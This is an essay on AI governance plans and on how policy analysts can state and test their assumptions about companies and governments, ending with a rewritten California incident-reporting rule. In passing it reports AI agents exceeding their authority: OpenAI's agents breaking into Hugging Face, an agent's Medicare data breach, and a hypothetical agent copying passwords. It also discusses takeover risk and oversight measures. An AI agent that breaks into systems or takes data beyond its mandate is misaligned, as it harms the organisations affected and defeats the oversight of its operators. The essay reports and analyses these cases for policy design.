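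Shlegeris's advice then depends on the other companies. If the careless company is clearly ahead, more responsible companies behind it should perhaps do safety research that the leader could import, even at the expense of making their own systems safer. If several companies are level and only some are careless, the ten concerned employees should concentrate on keeping their own employer from causing a disaster and leave research for the common good to people at more responsible companies. In both cases, outsiders who care about the problem will far outnumber the ten, so even outsiders who can't influence the chief executive can help by preparing work that the ten can use.

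Several people who replied to Shlegeris thought that ten such employees would have much less influence than he supposes. One, with experience at Google, argued that almost anything useful they did would disrupt other people's work, if only because a safety team has to keep asking others for information. Shlegeris imagined the ten having 3% of the company's computing power. The same critic replied that in a company of 1,000 researchers, ten people might start with 1% and end up with about 0.3%, because managers would think their work less useful than everyone else's. Others pointed out that the company could keep the ten out of its most important project or stop hiring people like them.

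Shlegeris partly agreed, saying that some of the ten would need more political skill than safety researchers usually have. The critic also thought that a team could do useful work with 0.3% of the computing power. So the doubt is mainly about cooperation inside the company. An adviser could try to improve that cooperation by proposing safeguards that colleagues want anyway, such as monitoring that also finds ordinary product faults.

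Whether the ten should stay is a harder question. One reply in the discussion advised safety staff not to leave a company that has very few of them, but made an exception for Anthropic, where plenty of colleagues would carry on the work. Another counted about six people who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they left. Anyone who has concluded that they can achieve nothing inside a company has evidence that Shlegeris lacks. But OpenAI shelved a finished model in September 2026 after it did badly in alignment tests, which suggests that safety staff there had more influence by then than the ten in his scenario.

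### A playbook instead of a plan

Before Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, he proposed another way to cope with uncertainty about political will. His *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023) distinguishes a plan, which works only if several unlikely things all go right, from a playbook, a set of measures that each help a little if they partly succeed and a lot if they fully succeed. Each measure should be worth taking even if everyone badly neglects the others. Karnofsky did not think the world needed a single plan, because he thought there was a real chance of avoiding disaster even if the effort devoted to AI risk never grew.

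He recommended four kinds of measure:

- **Alignment research.** Modest progress might be enough if the first very capable systems turn out to be easy to align.
- **Standards and monitoring.** Companies would agree on tests for dangerous abilities and on what to do when a model has them.
- **A careful AI company.** It could pay for safety research, give concerned people experience, and set an example that others copy.
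- **Information security.** Even imperfect protection could make stealing a model take months.

The standards are the most relevant when companies' motives are doubtful. Karnofsky imagined a vague, voluntary standard that several leading companies adopt, some sincerely and others because they want good publicity or expect regulation and hope to shape it. Companies that refused would have more trouble attracting staff and customers, as he thought had happened with farm animal welfare. A company could cheat by choosing a lenient auditor, or abandon the standard as long as it said so. He still expected the standard to help, because governments would later hire the people and copy the methods it had produced.

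Some of what Karnofsky described has happened. Twelve developers had published safety frameworks by 2025, and California now requires large developers to publish one. But his standard would also have forbidden companies to scale up a dangerous model without strong assurances, and four of the leading developers, including Anthropic, have since weakened or dropped their promises to pause. A standard that companies join for mixed reasons seems to spread well but lose the requirement that would cost them the most.

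*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* supports Karnofsky's preference for independent measures. It counts eight conditions that must all hold for Google's safety plan to work. If each were 90% likely and independent of the rest, there would be a 43% chance that all eight hold.

The measures in a playbook may interfere with one another. For example, a careful company might speed up the race, and a standard might slow down only the careful companies. Karnofsky acknowledged both dangers and called helping an AI company the intervention with the greatest potential for harm. He also disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic and owned a large stake in it.

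### A plan with one ideal actor

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A", relies on the kind of chain that Karnofsky wanted to avoid. Greenblatt co-wrote it with Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, among others, the latter two known for *AI 2027*, a story about how a race could end in disaster. *AI 2040* is also a story, but it recommends a course of action. In it, companies would build superintelligence, AI better than the best humans at everything, in 2030 if left alone, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

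Scott Alexander (2026), who helped write Plan A but is not one of its named authors, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the story makes the United States "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat". Every other country in the story acts in its own interest and tries to thwart the Americans when doing so benefits it. The plan therefore makes ideal assumptions about the US government and non-ideal assumptions about all others.

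This division makes sense for advice to the United States. Plan A tells an American president what would follow from a certain choice, and the president can make the plan's assumption true by making that choice. No American president can make China trustworthy, so a plan that required it would fail even if Washington followed every instruction. Kokotajlo, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), thinks it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good" to an audience that will probably not listen. In Enoch's terms, Plan A takes the noncompliance of third parties as given, but not the recipient's.

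#### How the deal would work

The president proposes a joint system of AI regulation, and China accepts because it shares some of the fears and is losing the race, so that an enforced tie would suit it. Neither side trusts the other. The deal must therefore be "trustless", meaning that each side gains from it even if the other cheats as hard as it can. Alexander describes how the two governments make cheating difficult:

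1. They take joint control of new AI chips. This is the easy part, because only a few companies design the chips and only a few factories can make them.
2. They find the existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and sales records reveal where many of the others went. The authors estimate that this would locate 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can check what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.

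A government that hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips could train a dangerous AI in secret, but by the plan's calculations it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is one limit on how long the slowdown can safely last. Treaties also break down, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did after about two years, and better chips will eventually let people train dangerous models on equipment too small to track. The plan therefore calls for AI to keep improving at a controlled rate until the mid-2030s, then stay at the level of the best human experts while billions of copies work on alignment.

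Two other features limit what each side could gain by breaking the deal. First, data centres that train new models would publish everything they do, which would let companies in other countries catch up and show everyone whether a model was being trained dangerously. Second, the new data centres would be easy to destroy. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, in a podcast recorded in August 2026, that ten times as much computing power might make AI research three times as fast, so a race that resumed after years of building would be faster than the one the deal had stopped. Both governments would therefore have switches that disable the new centres. A cruder alternative is for China to build its centres in Canada and the United States to build its own in Mongolia, where the other side could seize them.

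#### Whose wisdom the plan needs

The assumption about America must hold for more than one decision, because a deal lasting from 2029 to 2040 would need support from the winners of at least three presidential elections and from Congress, which would have to fund it. Alexander admits that better technology does not explain where the political will comes from. In the story, it comes from trustworthy AI advisers that help voters and politicians see which policies will work. This extends the ideal assumption from a president to the whole electorate and makes it depend on a product that nobody has built yet.

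A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement similarly complained that the plan assumes politicians in 2028 will see AI as its authors do, as a race with China towards superintelligence. The reader also asked why a government that feared the AI companies would not take them over. Nationalising an unpopular industry might well be easier to explain to voters than a treaty with China, and it would create the concentrated power that the plan tries to avoid.

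### What the critics say about the other governments

The paper claims to assume realistic behavior from everyone except the United States, so the most damaging objections are about how other governments would behave or what Americans would have to give them.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, first objects that the plan explains in detail how each country could watch the other and destroy its data centres, but not how the two would decide what to forbid. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents shout, threaten and bargain by telephone until China gives way. The essay points out that countries normally sign agreements to replace this kind of contest with a procedure, such as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes.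 Few governments would give a rival the ability to wreck their most valuable industry without first knowing how the two would settle disagreements.

The threat of destruction may also work less well than it does with nuclear weapons. A government can detect incoming missiles by radar, but its evidence that an AI is dangerous might be the opinions of a divided panel of experts. A country that depended less on AI than its rival could also gain by destroying both sides' data centres. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include, that he would welcome a better design, and that transparency and the threat of destruction are better than no agreement. This is a good answer to whether the deal would help once it existed, but the critic's main point was that governments might not sign it.

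The second objection is that China may not want a deal. The critic puts the American lead at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, robots, electricity and many other things. China's leaders might not believe that an eight-month lag in one technology could ruin them, even if it could. Kokotajlo conceded that this would weaken his argument, but added that if China caught up, the United States would be more interested in a deal, because the side falling behind has more reason to want one.

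That reply doesn't remove the difficulty, because both countries have to want the deal at the same time. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would be attracted by access to American research and time for its companies to catch up, and that these are what Washington is most likely to refuse. If the United States kept a decisive lead, Beijing would see the agreement as containment. *Total research transparency would be nice*, which is sympathetic to the idea, also accepts that a government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give away their secrets. In the story, none of this stops the deal, because the United States is wise. The ideal assumption about America therefore also hides a bargaining problem, and a negotiator who relied on the plan would need to know the least generous offer China would accept.

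The critic's third objection is that the plan would let governments read nearly everything people do with AI. The plan guarantees that some companies will store no customer data, but the critic calculates that this guarantee would cover the equivalent of at most 100,000 chips worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run without it. The plan also bans further releases of advanced models that people could run on their own computers. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that customers' conversations would be no more exposed than they are today. He replied to the critic that the other plans would be worse for privacy because fewer companies and countries would have leading models. He also said that Plan A would still work with much more private use and without the ban.

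Another participant in that discussion objected that for any plan that spreads power widely, there is a nearly identical one in which the governments carrying it out keep the power, and they would prefer the second. The inspections in Plan A would catch China deceiving the United States, or the reverse, but they give neither government a reason to stop the other from spying on its own citizens. Kokotajlo answered that a group of governments, some of them democratic, would be much less dangerous than one dictator, but agreed that AI tends to concentrate power under any plan.

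One of the strongest claims for Plan A is that a partial or clumsy version would still do a lot of good. Greenblatt, as Mowshowitz quotes him, thinks the plan is worth promoting for this reason, though he considers it unlikely to happen. He may be right about verification, since governments that distrust each other want it for their own protection. But governments would choose which parts to adopt, and they would find the protections for citizens easiest to leave out.

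Several critics could not tell which parts of the story were forecasts and which were hopes. Richard Ngo, who had helped improve the plan, wrote about this problem in an essay called *Selective Optimism*. For example, the group of governments in the story makes wise decisions about when to pause and which models to release, and a reader cannot tell whether the authors expect this or only hope for it. According to Mowshowitz, Thomas Larsen, who led the project, answered by pointing to a supplement that separates the two. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* grants that events will obviously never follow the plan exactly and defends planning. The supplement is the better reply, though someone who read only the main story could easily mistake a hope for a prediction.

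### Shutting AI development down

Some people favor plans that need more political will than Plan A. *AI 2040* describes one, "Plan S", which would shut down advanced AI development. *AI 2040* says it takes Plan S seriously but doesn't recommend it. It argues that such an agreement would be hard to win support for and would not last, whereas Plan A gives every country a share of enormous growth as a reason to stay in the agreement.

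The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model and forbid research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI. The restrictions would remain until development could continue safely. The draft does not assume a wise government, and MIRI's researchers acknowledged that the political will for the treaty did not yet exist.

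MIRI's draft and Plan A both assume that the parties will cheat, and both rely on tracking chips. But Plan A would publish research so that everyone can inspect it, while MIRI's draft would ban dangerous research, because a sufficiently efficient method might let somebody build superintelligence with few chips. A research ban is harder to verify than a limit on data centres, and it restricts what scientists may say to one another. In a discussion of Plan A, Kokotajlo said he is open to harsher measures if there is political will for them and someone can reduce the harm they would do.

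Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, thinks Plan A would probably fail as written. It could still, in his view, produce evidence that scares leaders into a full shutdown, which he thinks has a chance of working. If he is right, an adviser could recommend Plan A first because it requires less political will, and expect its inspections to create the will for a shutdown. But the growth that Plan A promises would also create powerful groups with a lot to lose from a shutdown.

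### How fast political will moved in 2026

Kokotajlo began revising his odds within weeks, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and he learned more about the incident. He raised the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18%, according to the host of the Lawfare podcast, and lowered the chance that governments and companies would keep racing from 30% to 20%. The other seven points must have gone to outcomes in between, such as a short slowdown by American companies. The three-point increase is also small compared with his team's published range for Plan A, which is 5% to 20%.

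He was also encouraged by the July letter on pacing AI from employees of AI companies, and by the favourable response of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the autumn, Amodei proposed a federal law with a similar aim. By August, Kokotajlo regretted that almost nothing important happens in his story until the deal with China. He now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that voters want such rules for reasons unrelated to China, and that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn so much from them.

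The elections of November 2026 partly support him. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and the law firm WilmerHale noted that candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, talking about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. In an AP-NORC poll that October, most American adults said AI was developing too fast. The publication Transformer judged that AI had not decided many votes outside some local contests, but that campaign groups in favour of safety rules had done well and those backed by the industry had done badly. It also thought strong legislation had become much more likely.

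These voters worried mostly about harms they could already see. Politicians can respond with rules on data centres and chatbots, which would do little to prevent an AI takeover. The political will these plans require is a willingness to make sacrifices, and answering a poll requires none. No candidate for Congress campaigned on giving American research to China. The results are therefore better evidence of political will for domestic regulation than for Plan A. Until January 2029, a bill would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

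In *AI 2040*, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner acts in 2029, a year before companies would otherwise have built superintelligence. Kokotajlo himself considers that schedule rather slow. When Rodriguez interviewed him in July, his middle estimate was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, before the new president took office. If he is right, the election comes too late, and political will has to appear under the present government or inside the companies, where Greenblatt wanted people to focus their efforts.

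Political will can appear quickly in an emergency. A supporter of the plan, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that hardly anyone in January 2020 would have predicted the large unemployment benefits that the Trump administration paid a few months later in the pandemic. Alexander hopes that politicians who need a plan in a crisis will use one that already exists. The pandemic is an imperfect comparison because people could count Covid deaths every day, while a misaligned AI might hide what it was doing until it was too late.

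The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, who doesn't know whether superintelligence is close, suggests the two sides agree now on what would count as a serious warning, such as unemployment above 25%. If enough of these events happened, the sceptics would become more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make the agreement and why anyone would keep it, because people have already ignored many such red lines. Winter and Bullock's proposed conditional rules would partly address these concerns, since sceptics could vote for a rule they expected never to apply.

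## How can a policy analysis state and test its assumptions about the actors?

Readers of *AI 2040* could not always tell which of its assumptions about governments were forecasts and which were hopes. An analyst can prevent this confusion by writing down what each recommendation needs from whom:

1. Name every actor the recommendation relies on, including those who only have to refrain from something, such as rivals who must not overtake. If parts of an organisation want different things, list the parts.
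2. State what each actor has to want and what it has to be able to do.
3. Cite evidence for each assumption, preferably what the actor did when it last faced a similar choice. If there is no evidence, admit it.
4. Explain what happens if the assumption is false. Some policies then merely achieve less, while others do harm. Either way, the analyst should recommend a fallback.

Chatham House, a London think tank, gives similar advice on AI policy in general and adds that analysts should ask whose interests an assumption serves. The answer matters most when weighing evidence. Developers gain from a law that assumes they are honest, and audit firms gain from one that assumes audits work, so each group's claims about itself should count for less.

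Some recent work carries out parts of this procedure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes California's SB 53 as trusting developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, because they have much of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) examined the assumption that developers will cooperate voluntarily with the AI Security Institute. The committee warns that if they stop, the institute may lose access to models before release and hear nothing about incidents. It wants a separate regulator with legal powers, including the power to pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and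 Security*. That remedy also assumes the regulator could enforce its powers, which is doubtful because, as the committee points out, American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models.

*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, goes as far as the fourth step. A strong AI bill would probably need to survive a veto by President Trump, which takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 and at least 250, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts that they could get those votes for a bill with any force. As a fallback, he would pass the measures that both parties already like, such as making companies protect their model weights from Chinese theft.

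### Start from the person who has to act

On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations from a panel of four experts. One was to cut the time developers have to report critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A top-down plan for this is simple. The legislature sets the deadline, a state office designs a form, and companies fill it in.

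Elmore (1979), in *Backward mapping*, called this approach forward mapping. As the course notes *Policy Implementation* summarise his objection, it assumes without question that policymakers control the organisations, politics and technology that decide how a policy works in practice. Elmore proposed working in the opposite direction:

1. Describe the specific behaviour that creates the need for a policy, at the point where officials meet people making their own choices.
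2. Work out what would change that behaviour.
3. Move up one level at a time, asking what people at each level can do to affect the behaviour and what they would need to do it.
4. Write the policy last, and put the resources where they have the most effect.

The method, applied to the 48-hour rule, starts with an engineer who discovers that an agent has logged in to another company's server. She needs a record of what the agent did, time to read it, and a manager who will not resent the news. The head of security can pay for better records. A company lawyer decides whether the event meets the legal definition. The state office, at the top, controls only the deadline, the form and perhaps the penalty. A shorter deadline does not help the engineer until she knows something has happened.

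OpenAI learned of the June Medicare breach only in August and told the Australian government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which cites The Guardian. A 48-hour limit from discovery would have brought the report forward by two to six weeks, but it would not have shortened the one to three months that OpenAI took to notice the breach. The delay therefore seems to have come from a lack of capacity until August and from choice after that, although the company may have spent some of the later weeks establishing what the agent had taken.

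Backward mapping tends to favour giving discretion to the people closest to the problem, which works well for a teacher or nurse who shares a programme's aims. The engineer, however, works for the company the state is trying to regulate, and she has only as much discretion as it allows. The method identifies what she needs but does not ensure that the company will provide it.

### Count the conditions

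Following the 48-hour rule from the engineer to the state office produces a list of conditions that all have to hold:

1. The company records what its agents do.
2. Somebody examines the records soon enough.
3. That person recognises the incident.
4. They tell someone senior.
5. The event meets the legal definition.
6. The company reports it truthfully.
7. The state office understands the report.
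8. The office has the power and the will to act on it.

If each of the eight conditions is 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this kind of calculation famous in 1973 with a study of a federal jobs programme in Oakland. Awkwardly, it implies that hardly any government programme should succeed.

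Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined the model and concluded that there was no empirical basis for the probabilities and that it fitted only one special case. Its result depends heavily on independence and on each step having a single chance:

| Assumption about the eight conditions | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|
| Independent, with one attempt at each | 17% |
| Independent, with a second attempt wherever the first fails | 72% |
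| All with the same cause, so that they hold or fail together | 80% |

Conditions that concern the same actor probably share a cause. A company that wants to report its incidents will usually keep records, read them and tell the truth, while an unwilling company may do none of these. So for the first six conditions, the analyst learns more by asking whether the company is willing to report than by estimating each step separately.

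Counting is still useful for deciding where a backup would help most. With the 80% figures and independence, a report reaches the state office 26% of the time. If the victims of a break-in could also report it, and did so half the time whatever the developer did, the chance that a report arrives would rise to 63%, and the chance that the whole chain works would rise from 17% to 40%. This second route exists in practice. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents partly from companies that rogue agents had broken into.

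### Write out the story

A list of conditions doesn't show how the actors will react to one another. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a test for this, which the group intended to apply to its own recommendations:

1. Write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. One page is enough.
2. At each point, ask what happens next.
3. Ask whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If somebody passes up an obvious gain, explain why.
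4. Ask "what if" questions, such as what happens if the chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator.
5. Change the proposal wherever the story breaks down, and write it again.

The group tests the example of legal liability, which would make developers pay for the harm they cause. In its scenario, an American company in 2027 is using an AI it does not fully trust to make its research 50 times faster, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company can carry on and risk losing control of the AI, or stop and lose its lead. The prospect of a lawsuit has little effect on this choice. The group accepts that liability might help in other scenarios, such as those in which criminals misuse an AI and the courts can still collect damages afterwards. The test also changed the group's own plan, which was for the United States and China to agree on a pause. The group realised that much of the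 technology for checking compliance would not exist in time, so it added a crash programme to build it earlier in the scenario.

A short story about the 48-hour rule shows two points where it could fail. An agent breaks into a small software firm and copies some passwords. Nine days later an engineer notices and tells her manager. The company's lawyers point out that nobody has been hurt, decide that the incident is not "critical", and do not report it. Something similar has already happened. According to GovAI, California officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

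If the analyst then widens the definition so that the company has to report, the story is still not in equilibrium, because the deadline starts to run only when the company discovers an incident. A company that dislikes reporting can look less often, and a shorter deadline with a bigger fine gives it more reason to do so. The rule therefore needs a second requirement, such as a duty to keep records of what agents do and let an outsider search them.

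The question about equilibrium assumes that actors pursue their interests sensibly. One reader of the proposal objected that President Trump's tariffs and export policies seem to follow ego or whim, and that a public insult could change American policy without changing anyone's interests. The objection is fair, and an analyst can partly answer it by writing a version in which one leader behaves erratically. Detailed stories also seem more probable than they are, as the group warns, so a proposal that does well in one plausible story has only passed a minimum test. Chatham House recommends playing out the worst result of a policy as well as the best. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* combines six uncertainties into five contrasting futures and leaves out any action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see how it fares in each.

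### Look for options that do tolerably in many futures

Robust decision making, a method that researchers at RAND developed, replaces a handful of stories with hundreds or thousands of computer runs. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

1. The people making the decision agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
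2. Analysts run a model many times, each time with a different set of assumptions, to see how a proposed plan performs.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate success from failure.
4. They compare the options, or return to the first step with a better plan.

In one of their cases, a cost estimate depended on an assumption about what a future Congress would do. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. In 2002 Congress passed a law promising to help insurers with the losses from very large attacks if they offered cover against attacks of all sizes. When Congress debated renewing the law in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. They assumed that, after an attack, a future Congress would give nothing to owners without insurance.

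RAND instead let that compensation vary from nothing to the whole loss, and ran its model on thousands of combinations of values for 17 uncertain quantities. The two that mattered most were the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay and the chance of an attack costing more than $40 billion, about twice the losses of 2001. Renewing the law, as Congress did, saved taxpayers money in the model across a very wide range of both. The two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any compensation above zero.

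RAND also tested a Californian water agency's plan, which included a 600% increase in recycled water. The plan missed its cost goal in about 120 of 200 possible futures. RAND had varied the agency's ability to carry out the plan, but the failures came from a combination of three other conditions, all related to climate. So the method can also show that a doubtful assumption about an actor matters less than it seems. The failures fell to about 30 if the agency started with the same plan but reviewed it every five years and corrected it whenever the gap between supply and demand grew too large.

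AI policy has no model as dependable as the water agency's, but the reasoning is still useful without one. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers' frameworks implicitly assume prevention will succeed. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file what they would do in specified emergencies, what would trigger those actions, and what resources they had set aside. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. This would turn some assumptions about motives into promises that others could check, though Mengesha expects companies to resist because vague plans preserve their bargaining power.

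In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues rely on judgement alone to find robust options. They ask, among other things, that a measure be cheap or clearly beneficial even if AI never automates AI research, that it not put more cautious developers at a disadvantage, and that it not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. One of their seven areas for action is extending the American lead over China, which they argue would give the United States more leverage in negotiations. Whether this is low-regret depends on how China responds, so the test can give the wrong answer if it leaves out a possible reaction.

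### Three rules for a developer of unknown motives

This example shows how the best rule depends on an assumption about motives. Suppose a regulator can require a developer to report on its own safety, send in auditors, or rely on self-reporting and send auditors only when warning signs appear. The scores are invented and measure the harm each rule avoids, out of 100.

| Rule | Willing developer | Unwilling developer |
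|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | 80 | 10 |
| Audits | 65 | 50 |
| Self-reporting, with audits triggered by warning signs | 75 | 40 |

With a willing developer, audits score lower than self-reporting because the developer's staff spend time preparing for auditors instead of looking for problems. If *p* is the chance that the developer is willing, the average scores are 10 + 70*p* for self-reporting, 50 + 15*p* for audits and 40 + 35*p* for the mixed rule. Audits are best when *p* is below 50%, the mixed rule from 50% to about 86%, and self-reporting above that.

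| Chance that the developer is willing | Self-reporting | Audits | Mixed rule | If the regulator knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31 | 54.5 | 50.5 | 59 |
| 50% | 45 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 65 |
| 70% | 59 | 60.5 | 64.5 | 71 |
| 90% | 73 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 77 |

The last column gives the average score if the regulator knew the developer's motives before choosing, and so picked self-reporting for a willing developer and audits for an unwilling one. Information about motives can add at most the difference between this score and that of the best of the three rules. The difference is greatest, at 7.5 points, when the chance is 50%, and falls to 4 points at 90%.

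Investigations can be wrong. If one identifies the developer's type correctly 80% of the time, and the regulator starts with a 50% chance that the developer is willing, a favourable finding raises that chance to 80%, and the mixed rule then scores 68. An unfavourable finding lowers it to 20%, and audits then score 53. The two findings are equally likely, so the average score is 60.5, and the investigation is worth 3 points. An investigation that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing to a regulator who starts at 20%, because even a favourable finding would raise the chance only to 27%, and the regulator would still send auditors.

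A regulator with no idea of *p* could compare how far each rule might fall short of the best one. Depending on the developer, self-reporting can score up to 40 points less than the best rule, audits up to 15 less and the mixed rule up to 10 less. The mixed rule is therefore the most robust by this measure. A regulator who cared only about the worst score would choose audits, which never score below 50.

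Most laws also cover several developers. If the least careful one determines the harm, as when models help people make pathogens, the regulator needs to know the chance that all of them are willing. If five developers are each independently 90% likely to be willing, the chance that all of them are is 59%, so the mixed rule is best, even though self-reporting would be best for any one of them alone. With seven developers, the chance is 48%, and audits are best.

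### How such an analysis can mislead

Nobody has measured these scores, and Alexander's complaint about Pressman and Wildavsky applies to them too. An analyst can reduce the problem by reporting how far a score would have to move before the advice changed. For example, the mixed rule scores 40 with an unwilling developer because the warning signs are supposed to bring in auditors. If that score were below about 23, the mixed rule would not be the best choice at any value of *p*. The regulator would then need to judge whether the warning signs would really appear. California's experience is discouraging, since even the break-in at Hugging Face was too minor to require a report.

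The example treats *p* as a fixed fact about the developer, but the rule itself can change it. Suppose self-reporting lets careless rivals cheat unnoticed, and the resulting competitive pressure lowers the chance that a developer stays willing from 90% to 70%. Self-reporting would then score 59 instead of 73, while audits would still score 63.5 if they kept the chance at 90%. Audits could also lower *p* by making willing developers resentful. An analyst should therefore estimate *p* separately for each rule, and again after a year or two, because unwilling developers will learn which signs bring in the auditors and avoid producing them.

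An analyst may also have reasons to flatter the client. A consultant paid by a developer could easily write 90% where an outsider would write 60%, and in the example that changes the advice from the mixed rule to self-reporting. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The prospect of a future job may also influence an analyst. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and that one of its advisers, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. This is not evidence that either shaded the analysis, but the disclosure lets readers allow for the possibility.

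Disclosing a flattering estimate doesn't correct it. It would help if someone with no stake in the answer set the probabilities before anyone calculates which rule is best. The analyst can also publish the threshold along with the estimate. A bare recommendation of self-reporting is hard to challenge, but if the analyst writes that "self-reporting is best only if the developer is at least 86% likely to be willing", readers can compare that figure with the developer's record.

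### One recommendation, rewritten

Besides the 48-hour deadline, the California panel recommended more reporting of incidents to government agencies. The table applies the four-step procedure to this advice.

| Actor | What the rule needs | Evidence | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's engineers | They notice incidents quickly | OpenAI took a week to learn of the Hugging Face break-in, and at least a month for Medicare | The clock starts late, and the shorter deadline saves little |
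| The developer's managers | They report once they know | OpenAI told Australia at least two weeks after learning of the breach, but has published 19 cases of misbehaviour | Reports come late or not at all, and the state may mistake silence for safety |
| The legislature | Its definition covers the incidents that matter | The Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold | Even an honest developer has nothing to report |
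| The state office | Its staff can judge a report within days | None yet; *Trust but Verify* counts the sorting of reports among California's early design choices | Reports pile up unread |

A version that made these assumptions explicit might read as follows:

> The law should require developers to send a short notice within 48 hours of discovering a critical safety incident, and a full account within 15 days. Any break-in by an AI agent should count as critical, even if no one is hurt. The deadline will help only with developers that detect incidents and are willing to report them, and recent cases give reason to doubt both. Developers should therefore keep records of what their agents do, including agents used only inside the company, and an auditor chosen by the state should search a sample of these records every few months. Organisations that agents break into should be able to report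 to the office that receives the developers' notices. The state should review the rule after a year and increase the searches if outsiders found more than a tenth of the known incidents before the developer reported them. If the legislature will pass only one part, it should pass the wider definition of a critical incident.

Much of this comes from the panel, which also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise recommends that audits cover a company's internal use of its models. The wider definition resembles one in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the bill's four triggers for a report require no harm. The bill would also have a federal watchdog report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the companies they audit, which would test the assumption that they do.

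The last sentence of the rewritten version is the fallback, which puts the wider definition ahead of the shorter deadline because of the Hugging Face case. Under the old definition, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the break-in to California even with a 48-hour deadline, whereas the wider definition would have required a report within 15 days even under the old deadline. The one-tenth threshold for triggering more searches is a guess, and the legislature might prefer another figure, but it should choose one before the first year's results come in.
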